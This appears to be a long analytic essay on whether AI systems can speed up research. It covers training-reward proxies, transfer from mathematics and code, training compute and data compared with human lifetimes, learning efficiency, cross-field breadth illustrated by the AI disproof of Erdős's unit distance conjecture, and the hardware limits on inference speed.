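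Human science relies on stand-ins too. Universities hire and promote people partly for their publications and citations, and science has advanced anyway, so a stand-in needn't be perfect to be useful. But most scientists also have other reasons to care whether their results are true, whereas a training run optimises only for the score. Outsiders also find it hard to check how well any particular score was chosen. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, developers who release a research system typically publish the model and its training data, but no specification of the reward that others could rerun.

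### Does skill at checkable problems carry over?

The second objection is that skills learned from mathematics and code may not transfer to other work. Developers could train only on these subjects to avoid using poor proxies for research quality, but skill at solving problems with definite answers might do little to help a system choose a worthwhile question.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a controlled test of transfer. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the reward. One copy practised competition mathematics with an answer checker. Another practised ordinary chat requests, with a reward model that predicts which replies people prefer. These are three of their test scores, in per cent:

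| Training | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved coding a great deal, but training on chat improved it just as much, so the skill that transferred may not have been specifically mathematical. Mathematics training carried over only partly to open-ended chat. More training on checkable questions didn't close that gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many scored 30.3 on the chat test. Surprisingly, training on uncheckable requests improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, which suggests that developers needn't restrict themselves to checkable work to get its benefits.

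These were small models, and chat is not research. But DeepSeek's much larger model showed a similar pattern. One stage of training, mainly on checkable problems, raised its contest mathematics score from 59.0% to 74.0% but raised its score on the same kind of chat test only from 50.1% to 55.8%. A later stage that included rewards for human preferences raised the chat score from 62.1% to 87.6%.

Transfer can be uneven even within mathematics. AlphaProof had the same proof checker and the same kind of training for every topic. After its longest training on problem variants, it solved 75.7% of past olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

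AI models have moved from contest problems to research problems more successfully than many mathematicians expected. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants a week to answer ten research-level questions using AI models. The organisers chose questions unlikely to be in the models' training data, and the models solved more than half. In May, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. It is hard to tell how much of this ability transferred from contest problems, since the companies may also have trained the models on research mathematics. Either way, training on problems with known answers evidently doesn't prevent a model from solving other problems.

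In all these cases, people had chosen the question. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported in the summer of 2026 that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had been answers to problems Erdős posed. AlphaEvolve also depends on people. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) used it on three problems and left the mathematician to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics, interpret its output and supply the proofs.

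There is little evidence that AI systems can be optimised to choose research questions. Tong and colleagues' judge also did well on papers from after its training period and on fields it had not seen, and Goel and colleagues found that training on research plans in one field improved plans in others, so some of the ability to judge research transfers between subjects. But recognising which of two finished papers attracted more citations is much easier than thinking of the question behind the better one. AlphaProof works with a fixed library of mathematical concepts, and Hubert and colleagues say that building new theories and giving AI a sense of what is interesting are unsolved problems. King likewise says that inventing concepts a system's designers never specified has been an open challenge since the discovery programs of the 1970s.

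That may not hold research back very much at first, because people can go on choosing the questions. Erdős alone left thousands.

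## Training for longer than a human lifetime

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI system with a million years of practice, whereas a scientist gets perhaps forty. But Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training runs of more than about nine months make little sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. A training run can therefore exceed a human lifetime only in the amount of computing or experience it fits into those months.

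### Lifetimes of computing

Comparing a life with a training run in FLOP requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and relied most on a count of the signals that pass between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, and Carlsmith thinks each cell fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so the connections together carry 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If it takes between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain at any mental task, given the right software, which may be very hard to create.

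At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a human brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years (about 950 million seconds). Training GPT-4 took about 20 times that. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the brain's total. For newer models, outsiders have to estimate training compute from the size of the companies' data centres. In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, Vladimir Nesov (2026) estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a frontier model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, assuming 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% of full speed.

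| Brain estimate (FLOP per second) | 30-year lifetime (FLOP) | Lifetimes in GPT-4's training | Lifetimes in Nesov's 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 130,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 1,300 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 13 |

The true figure could lie outside this table. Carlsmith also looked at programs that imitate the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and scaled their computing up to the size of a whole brain. This gave 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which he treats as weak evidence that his main range is too low. At 10²⁰, a lifetime would take 10²⁹ FLOP, well beyond any of these training runs. Moderate errors matter less because training runs have grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, if the brain estimate were 25 times too low, models would reach any given number of lifetimes two years later.

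Carlsmith warns against treating his number as the brain's "equivalent". It is an estimate of the computing power that would probably be enough to match the brain, and a better design might need less. It also covers everything the brain does, including vision and balance, and only a small part of that is used to learn a subject like physics. Training runs clearly use a lot of computation compared with a human lifetime, but that doesn't show that a model has learned as much as a person would in 1,300 lifetimes.

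### Lifetimes of words

The difference is even bigger when counted in words. *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a paper on training small language models, estimates that a child has encountered between 100 million and a billion words by age 13. Nesov's 2026 model would have trained on about 160 trillion tokens. He guesses that perhaps half of the available data is text. If the same is true of its training data, the model would have read some 60 trillion words, at least 60,000 times as many as the child. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 1.4 million years to read that much. In that sense, the leading models may already have done a million years of reading, though spread over every subject people write about.

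Words leave out much of what a child takes in, because children also see and handle the things people talk about. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard, and recommends that later studies include what children see and handle.

Developers are also running short of text. Nesov assumes that about 200 trillion distinct tokens of training data exist, and estimates that a 2028 model would ideally train on 900 trillion, 4.5 times as many. Developers can make up part of the shortfall by building a larger model and training it on the same data more than once, which he thinks is plausible for up to four or five passes. That won't supply a thousand times more experience, so if AI systems are to get that much, most of it will have to come from practice they generate themselves.

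### Practice without human examples

Game-playing programs have done this for years. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, trained on about five million games, as Carlsmith notes. Its successor AlphaZero started in 2017 with only the rules of chess and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Someone who played ten games a day for 60 years would get through about 220,000, or one two-hundredth of AlphaZero's total. (The nine hours are slightly misleading, since DeepMind had 5,000 specialised chips generating games side by side.)

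OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight over a map. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game in ten months. A professional's 20,000 hours of practice amount to about 2.3 years of continuous play, so OpenAI Five needed roughly 20,000 times as much practice to reach a slightly higher level, and it could play only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. This is a very inefficient way to learn, but it worked because the games cost little to run and each one ended with a clear winner.

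Even this much practice can leave large gaps in skill. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against one of the leading self-taught programs. He used an encircling tactic that is rare in games between good players, so it had presumably appeared in very few of the millions of games the program played against itself.

### A million years of new mathematics

It is unclear what a system would do for a million years in a field that is only five years old. The figures below are illustrative, and several could be wrong by a factor of three or more without changing the conclusion.

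1. A mathematician who takes in or produces 4 tokens a second, about the pace of speech, for 2,000 hours a year gets through about 29 million tokens a year. A million years is then about 3 × 10¹³ tokens.
2. A field with 2,000 papers of 20,000 tokens each contains 4 × 10⁷ tokens.
3. Reading all of it once would take the mathematician about 17 months. Filling a million years with reading would mean some 700,000 passes.

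A commenter on Nesov's post cites a faster pace for human thought, about 13 tokens a second, which would more than triple the number of passes. Nesov expects repetition to be worthwhile for only four or five passes, so rereading takes up almost none of the time.

A model can learn more from a small library by rewriting it. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Zitong Yang and colleagues at Stanford took 1.3 million tokens of stories and articles and had a language model write 455 million tokens about the connections between the people and things in them. Training on this text raised a small model's accuracy on questions about the documents, answered without access to them, from about 39% to 56%. Training on the originals alone did not help. The same 350-fold expansion would turn the 2,000 papers into 14 billion tokens, or nearly 500 years of study, which still leaves more than 999,000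 years to fill.

The model must therefore spend almost all of the time practising on new problems whose answers can be checked. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each problem, as DeepSeek's did, and each attempt takes 30,000 tokens. A million years is then enough for about 60 million problems. If each of the 2,000 papers contains 20 theorems, the field has 40,000 theorems, and people or machines have to come up with about 1,500 worthwhile problems for each one.

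AlphaProof practised on an even larger number of formal statements, so the total isn't absurd. But those statements came from existing problems across established mathematics, which a new field wouldn't have. In chess, the rules alone generate endless practice because every game has a result. The definitions of a new mathematical field also generate endless statements, but many are trivial and many others are too hard for the model to learn from. To make the million years useful, the model would mainly need a program that kept writing problems just within its reach, each different enough from the last.

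The computing is much easier to find. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each *active parameter*, meaning each internal number that the model uses in processing that token. Two of the six go into running the model and four into working out how to adjust it. For a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, the cost of a million years is

6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Generating the attempts adds about a third to the computing needed. The total is close to what GPT-4's training took and about 2% of Nesov's estimate for a 2026 frontier model. He thinks such a model has about 1.3 trillion active parameters, and giving it the million years of practice would still take only about a quarter as much computing as its original training. Leading companies could afford this for a field they cared about, but useful practice is scarcer than computing.

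The time could also fit into a training run. At 60 tokens a second, roughly the practical speed Nesov expects for the largest models, about 60,000 copies would get through the tokens in three months. Each training step combines the attempts of many copies into one adjustment of the numbers they all share, so the model could gain much of what it would learn from a single long career.

Training resembles a million-year human life only in part, because copies of the model cannot learn from one another's attempts until a training step ends. If each step uses 5,000 problems, the whole programme has 12,000 steps, each drawing on about 80 years of work. The model therefore has 12,000 chances to build on what it has learned, whereas a person who lived for a million years could build today's idea on yesterday's hundreds of millions of times.

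MacAskill and Moorhouse also chose a favourable example. A five-year-old area of cell biology has no equivalent of a proof checker, and practice there would go only as fast as cells grow.

### How inefficiently models learn

The main objection to all these comparisons is that models learn much less than people do from each unit of experience. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, estimating that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans. In a footnote, they suppose that OpenAI's GPT-6 would be as capable as a person and would take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train. They divide that by 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime, a figure from work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

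So the estimate compares people with a model that did not yet exist, and it rests on two guesses about that model. It is also a ratio of amounts of computing, although sample efficiency often means how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. The online version of the paper qualifies the claim with "On some ways of measuring".

The size of the gap depends heavily on the estimates for both the AI system's training compute and the brain's computation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, assumes 10²⁸ FLOP for the first AI system that can take over AI research, which gives a gap of about 10,000. If a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP counted as a person's equal, the gap would be 1,000. A model's version number is a poor guide to its training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5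 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Keeping the 10²⁹ FLOP but using Carlsmith's range for the brain gives a gap of between 1,000 and ten million, and his highest retina-based figure would remove the gap.

The gap is clearer when measured in data, though part of it may reflect a difference in network size. The brain has at least ten times as many connections as the 10 trillion parameters Nesov infers for a 2026 model, and larger networks generally learn more from each example. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that, if the best balance of network size and data for AI systems also held for brains, a brain would learn from about 10,000 times more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime. Developers have so far found it cheaper to use a smaller network and more data, but as text runs short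 they can move some way towards the human arrangement of a very large network and little data.

Size probably isn't the whole explanation. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compares how vocabulary grows as children and models receive more language. Children's learning speeds up as they go, while models got only constant proportional returns on additional data. This was true even of models trained on speech addressed to children, so the kind of language children hear can't by itself explain the difference. Frank suggests that children's growing efficiency may be why they need so much less data. If the same is true of adults, it matters for research, where someone who understands a field well can often learn a new result from a single reading.

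Other researchers are trying to narrow the gap. The BabyLM challenge invites entrants to train models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters. *Once Upon a Time* tests whether predicting one word at a time is too fine-grained a way to learn. A small model wrote stories, and a larger one rated them for readability, coherence and creativity. One million words of this practice improved the small model's storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary next-word prediction. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's efficiency, because the larger model had learned from an enormous amount of text.

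Choosing the data well also helps, but perhaps less than hoped. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) kept the amount of text fixed and mixed in language from more children. The models became better at predicting what other children hear, but their grammar improved less clearly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use models' inefficiency at learning as evidence that progress could be fast. If brains learn so much more from the same amount of computing, better methods must be possible, and AI systems might find them. They put recent progress in training methods at about threefold a year, and at that rate a 100,000-fold gap would take about ten and a half years to close. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that better software could eventually have the same effect as a trillionfold increase in computing. This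 is a reasonable answer to the view that models will always learn badly, though it doesn't help developers who need a better learner this year.

### Learning after release

It may be fairer to compare a trained model with an experienced scientist than an untrained model with a newborn child, because research requires picking up new results. Models do much better on this comparison. A model can read a paper it has never seen and use the method a minute later, with no further training. It keeps the paper in its *context*, the text it can draw on while working, and its internal numbers don't change. When the context is cleared, the model loses what it learned from the paper. A context of a million tokens holds 50 papers of the length assumed above, so the five-year-old field would fill 40 such contexts. The model can search its notes for the right paper, but that is a poor substitute for having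 learned the subject.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems could be as good as people at using existing methods but worse at using methods they discover themselves, at least at first. When AI first matches people at AI research, it will rely heavily on the large amount of human writing about current methods. When it discovers a new method, there will be no textbooks, blog posts or code to learn from. Understanding an idea deeply also takes longer than finding it. Physicists understand general relativity much better today than Einstein did in 1917. The paper argues that this handicap would slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. Even if every step took, say, 50% longer, each step could still be shorter than the one before.

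Developers can also let a model's weights change as it meets new material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then learn from them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. Neural networks have long had this problem with forgetting, which is especially bad for research because researchers depend on what they learned before.

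Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided the difficulty by training a model on a single open problem. The model can be discarded afterwards, so it doesn't matter what else it forgets. It needs thousands of attempts to learn from one problem, which no mathematician would, but the cost is low enough that this hardly matters.

### Paying for training once

Training a model can be slow and expensive, but every copy starts with what the model learned. Human researchers each have to learn separately, so the world's ten million researchers have had about 200 million years of schooling in total, much of it spent on the same lessons.

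The 100,000-fold gap matters less when training compute is divided among many copies. If training takes 10²⁹ FLOP and 100,000 copies use the result, that is 10²⁴ FLOP per copy, the equivalent of one human lifetime. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a starting population of 100,000 AI researchers. With a million copies, each copy's share would be a tenth of a lifetime. For the 2026 model, 1,300 copies are enough to bring the share down to one lifetime.

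The reply is convincing where inefficient learning only means using more computing. A company can run a hundred million practice problems once and never have to repeat them. This also helps with learning after release, because the company can collect what thousands of copies have learned, train on it and give everyone the improved model, although no copy's discoveries reach the others until the next round of training.

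The advantage of longer training is much weaker where data are scarce. A million copies can share what a model learned from an experiment, but this doesn't make the experiment more informative. If a drug trial has 300 patients, every copy of a system that needs 3,000 cases to detect a pattern will miss it, while a doctor who needs 200 may find it.

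## Expertise in many fields at once

Each generation of researchers has more to learn than the last. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the *burden of knowledge*. His paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) argues that people cope by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly. Narrow specialists can do less on their own, so they have to work in larger teams. In one of his examples, Ted Hoff of Intel had the idea for the microprocessor, a general-purpose processor on a chip, but he needed Stan Mazor to help design its instructions and Federico Faggin to turn the design into working silicon.

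Jones tested the idea on American patents and looked up the ages of 55,000 inventors. The average age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The number of inventors per patent rose by about 17% per decade, a rate that would double team size in 44 years. Inventors also became more specialised. All three trends held across a wide range of technologies.

*Against the burden of knowledge*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that inventors may be older simply because populations are ageing, and that newcomers don't have to learn everything that came before (a chemist can skip alchemy). Jones had already examined ageing in *Age and Great Invention* (2010), a study of Nobel laureates and great inventors. He found that they began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its start, even after allowing for an older workforce,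 and that they didn't make up for it by producing more later in life. Newcomers can skip some old knowledge, but evidently not enough to keep their training short.

An AI system would avoid most of this burden, because pretraining covers nearly every field that people write about and the system doesn't have to choose one. It could also avoid the less obvious problem of knowing whom to invite onto a team. A specialist in one field has little idea which other fields contain the knowledge they lack, and a hundred fields make 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three.

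The benefit is less certain if AI only summarises the literature for human researchers. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model this arrangement and find that it can slow innovation under some conditions, because the summaries may leave out details that later prove valuable.

### Answers in two halves

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described what he called *undiscovered public knowledge*. Two published findings may together imply something that nobody knows, because nobody has read both.

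Swanson's example was Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold. One set of medical papers reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and that their platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, stuck together too easily. Another set, about diet, reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two sets rarely cited each other. Swanson read both and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In 1989 a trial with 32 patients found that it delayed attacks in the cold, though only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

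Swanson made the suggestion without a laboratory, but doctors had to run a trial to find out whether it was right. Most such chains of reasoning produce nothing useful. If a substance affects 50 things in the body, and each of those matters in 50 diseases, there are up to 2,500 suggestions to sort through.

### A puzzle about well-read models

Language models have read far more than Swanson. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why they had not made discoveries like his. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would keep noticing that a treatment for one condition ought to work for another. People were still asking this in 2025, and they had several explanations.

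One possible explanation is that nobody had asked the models to look for links between ideas. A scientist may notice one while their mind wanders, but a model does nothing until someone gives it a prompt. The writer Gwern Branwen proposed in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) that developers have a model repeatedly pick two unrelated ideas, search for a link, and pass anything promising to a critic. He expected nearly all of this work to be wasted.

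Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that further training makes a model forget, which keeps it from building up understanding as a scientist does. He also argues that no model can learn from data missing from its training set. The second argument doesn't apply to Swanson's case, where all the data had been published but nobody had combined them.

Models may also have given up too easily. Quanta Magazine reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price tried GPT-5.2 on unsolved mathematics problems in December 2025. The model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to word their prompts to make the problems seem easier.

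The simplest explanation is that earlier models reasoned too poorly to tell a good link from a bad one. Later events favour this explanation, and the explanation that nobody had asked, over Erden's, because models have begun to make connections even though they still forget when they learn. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten published solutions to nine more, which are examples of undiscovered public knowledge.

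### The unit distance problem

A much more impressive connection followed in May. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

Erdős saw that shrinking the grid gives more pairs of points exactly one unit apart. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, works through a grid of 23 rows of 23 points, spaced 1/√5 apart. Two points separated by one step across and two steps up are then exactly one unit apart, because 1² + 2² = 5. There are four such directions, and the grid has 1,848 unit pairs, compared with 1,012 when the points are spaced one unit apart. Bigger grids can replace the 5 with a number that is the sum of two squares in more ways, such as 65, which is both 1² +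 8² and 4² + 7².

This method gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The *c*/log log *n* term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as *n* grows. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best proven upper limit on the exponent was 4/3, from 1984.

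On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the conjecture. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model's construction has at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) unit pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where *δ* is a fixed positive number.

The construction generalises Erdős's grid. Each grid point can stand for a *Gaussian integer*, a number *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Some ordinary prime numbers split into two factors in this system, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Multiplying one factor from each of several such primes gives a number whose distance from zero is the same whichever factors are chosen. With *t* primes there are 2^*t* choices, and each gives another direction in which a point can have a partner at that distance. But extra primes make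 the distance longer, so the grid needs more points.

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with number systems of higher *degree*, whose elements each take more ordinary numbers to specify. (The Gaussian integers have degree 2.) In *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, Tao (2026) gives a rough calculation of why this helps. Suppose the degree is *D* and the *t* primes are all about as large as *T*.

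1. Each prime can split into *D* factors, which form *D*/2 pairs. There are then 2^(*Dt*/2) choices, so each point has about that many partners.
2. The construction needs about *n* = *T*^(*Dt*/2) points.
3. The number of unit pairs is about *n* × 2^(*Dt*/2), which equals *n*^(1 + log 2/log *T*).

Erdős kept the degree at 2 and used more and more primes. The primes had to get larger, so log 2/log *T* shrank towards zero. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and raised the degree, so the gain does not shrink.

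The calculation ignores the fact that in systems of high degree, a number may factor in more than one way, which can cancel the gain. The model needed an infinite series of systems in which this problem stays mild. Number theorists had known since the 1960s, from work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, how to show that such series exist. But this theory belongs to algebraic number theory, and hardly anyone expected it to matter for points on a plane.

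### How mathematicians received it

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version, with their opinions, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Timothy Gowers writes that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*. He was also relieved that it was a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. Thomas Bloom says the result shows how much number theory can contribute to such problems, but provides no powerful new geometric tools.

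Melanie Matchett Wood is more critical. The model's paper left out closely related earlier work, and she points out that readers can't learn from one success how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. This proof is sound, however. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version in 14,831 lines of Lean, which takes two older theorems as given.

People quickly improved the result. The model had given no figure for *δ*, and the nine mathematicians' simplified argument gave about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026) sharpened every step and reached 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, so doubling the number of points raises the number of unit pairs per point by about 1%. The online record *Erdős unit distance exponent* shows *δ* rising to 0.0358 by about 25 May, or about 2.5% per doubling. Several of the contributors worked with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Sawin also showed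 that this general method cannot take *δ* beyond about 0.243, which is below the old upper limit of one third.

The idea spread to other problems. Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, used number systems of high degree to disprove another conjecture associated with Erdős. The conjecture was that in any large set of numbers, either the sums of pairs or the products of pairs must be almost as numerous as possible. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, but nearly all the ideas were their own. Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, says that he did not know much algebraic number theory a month earlier. Evidently the burden of knowledge is much lighter for someone who already knows which field to learn. AI contributed more to a later result. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance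 problem* (2026) credits its decisive idea entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro.

### Was it breadth?

According to Bloom, for a human to have made the discovery, a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory to finish. Of these requirements, only knowing enough theory depends on breadth of expertise.

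Jacob Tsimerman's experience suggests that breadth was not enough. Tsimerman, a number theorist, had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but he found this "very scary" and knew that such attempts often fail. Sawin explains why the obvious first step is discouraging. If the degree stays fixed, a more complicated system gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's grid, so there is no hint that raising the degree further would help.

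Wood nevertheless makes a good case that breadth mattered. She believes the nine mathematicians could have found a counterexample with similar effort, but nobody had a reason to bring them together for this problem. Daniel Litt likewise suspects that specialisation has kept mathematicians from finding some good results. Whether or not combining known ideas counts as creativity, the model could attempt the problem without first assembling a team. It most plausibly succeeded because it had the necessary breadth and pursued an unpopular approach.

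Erdős's problems also suit AI unusually well. Most are short questions in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas of mathematics. Bloom had collected hundreds of them on a website and clarified the ambiguous ones, so companies could run a model through the whole list and announce the successes. A second DeepMind team did this in May and solved 9 of 353, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Litt notes that well-known problems are rarely solved by a short, clever argument, and that many mathematicians instead work on long programmes to develop theory.

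The Erdős problems were a convenient place to start, but AI's success in mathematics already extends beyond them. In May, Bloom told Physics World, for *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), that he knew of nothing interesting AI had done in category theory, a very abstract field. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more advances by its Astra model, and only three of them were solutions to Erdős problems.

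### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Reading everything a field has published is different from knowing how to work in it. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) says that a PhD supervisor passes on intuitions and a feel for when results are trustworthy, which nobody can fully document. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written instructions alone; they needed contact with people who had already built one.

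AI systems have picked up more of this seemingly unwritten know-how than one might expect. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems that experts designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Some of this knowledge must be scattered through the literature, or else models can infer it from what they have read.

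Answering questions is still easier than getting an experiment to work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. About 5% of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better at most of the individual tasks. The trial tested 2025 models advising beginners, so it is weak evidence about what a current system could do with a skilled technician or a robot, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lies in carrying out good advice.

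In mathematics, the unwritten knowledge is largely a sense of which approaches are worth the time. That sense helped keep people away from the unit distance construction. It is usually right, so a model without it will waste more attempts, but running each one costs perhaps a few hundred dollars, whereas a mathematician would spend months on it.

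## Thinking faster than a person

A mathematician can spend months on an approach that turns out not to work, and much of that time goes on steps that each depend on the one before. Extra copies of an AI could try other approaches in the meantime, but only greater serial speed would shorten the work on this one. Greater speed wouldn't improve the steps themselves, so an AI that made an early mistake would still reach the wrong conclusion.

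### Neurons and chips

Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor goes through about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. If an AI system thought faster than a person by the same factor, it could do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

But a chip does very little in one cycle. To write one token, a language model must make a full pass through its *layers*, the successive stages of calculation that make up the network. The first layer works on the text so far, each later layer on the output of the one before, and the last gives a probability for every possible next token. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer. Llama 3 405B, a freely available model from Meta, has 126 layers and uses all of its 405 billion parameters in every pass.

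OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes about 45 tokens a second at its highest effort setting, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of measurements by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. At that speed, each token takes 22 milliseconds, enough time for a chip running at two billion cycles a second to complete 44 million cycles and for a fast neuron to fire about four times. A person speaking briskly produces about 4 tokens a second, so the model produces tokens about eleven times as fast.

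The comparison of neurons with chips also leaves out how much a brain does in parallel, which Good had already allowed for in 1965.

### Why a pass takes so long

A chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch the numbers it needs. The weights (the model's internal numbers) are mostly stored in separate memory, and the chip has to read them again for every token. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* gives the example of an H100, which takes 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory. A model that filled one H100 and used all its weights for each token could therefore make at most 42 passes a second.

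Developers get around this by dividing the model among many chips, which read their shares of the weights simultaneously. The chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and none can go on until the combining is finished. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculated how fast such a system could possibly run. For Llama 3 405B on 128 chips, the sum goes roughly like this:

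1. The weights take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each. The chips read 4,000 gigabytes a second each, or 512,000 together, so reading the weights takes 0.79 milliseconds.
2. The chips combine results three times in each of the 126 layers, at 1.5 microseconds a time. That adds 0.57 milliseconds.
3. The arithmetic takes less time than the reading and can overlap with it, so it adds nothing.
4. The total is 1.36 milliseconds per token, or about 740 tokens a second.

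Davies and colleagues get 776 tokens a second for short texts with 128 chips and 86 with eight, so 16 times as many chips make the model only nine times faster. Even with infinitely fast memory, the 0.57 milliseconds spent combining results for each token would limit the model to about 1,800 tokens a second.

The 1.5-microsecond figure is also optimistic for ordinary equipment. Epoch AI reports that one standard method takes 30 microseconds on a machine with H100s, even to combine a single byte. If every combination took that long, combining alone would take 11 milliseconds per token, and the model could not exceed about 90 tokens a second however good its memory was. That limit is much closer to the speeds companies usually sell. Cerebras (2026), which makes chips the size of a dinner plate, says that past a certain point more chips make a model slower, because each one adds to the time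 spent combining.

Epoch AI estimates that, for models that use all their weights for each token, speed falls roughly with the square root of model size and rises roughly with the cube root of memory speed. A model four times as large would run at half the speed, and the chips would need eight times the memory speed to make up for it. So AI systems may not get much faster per token as chips improve if developers keep making the models bigger.

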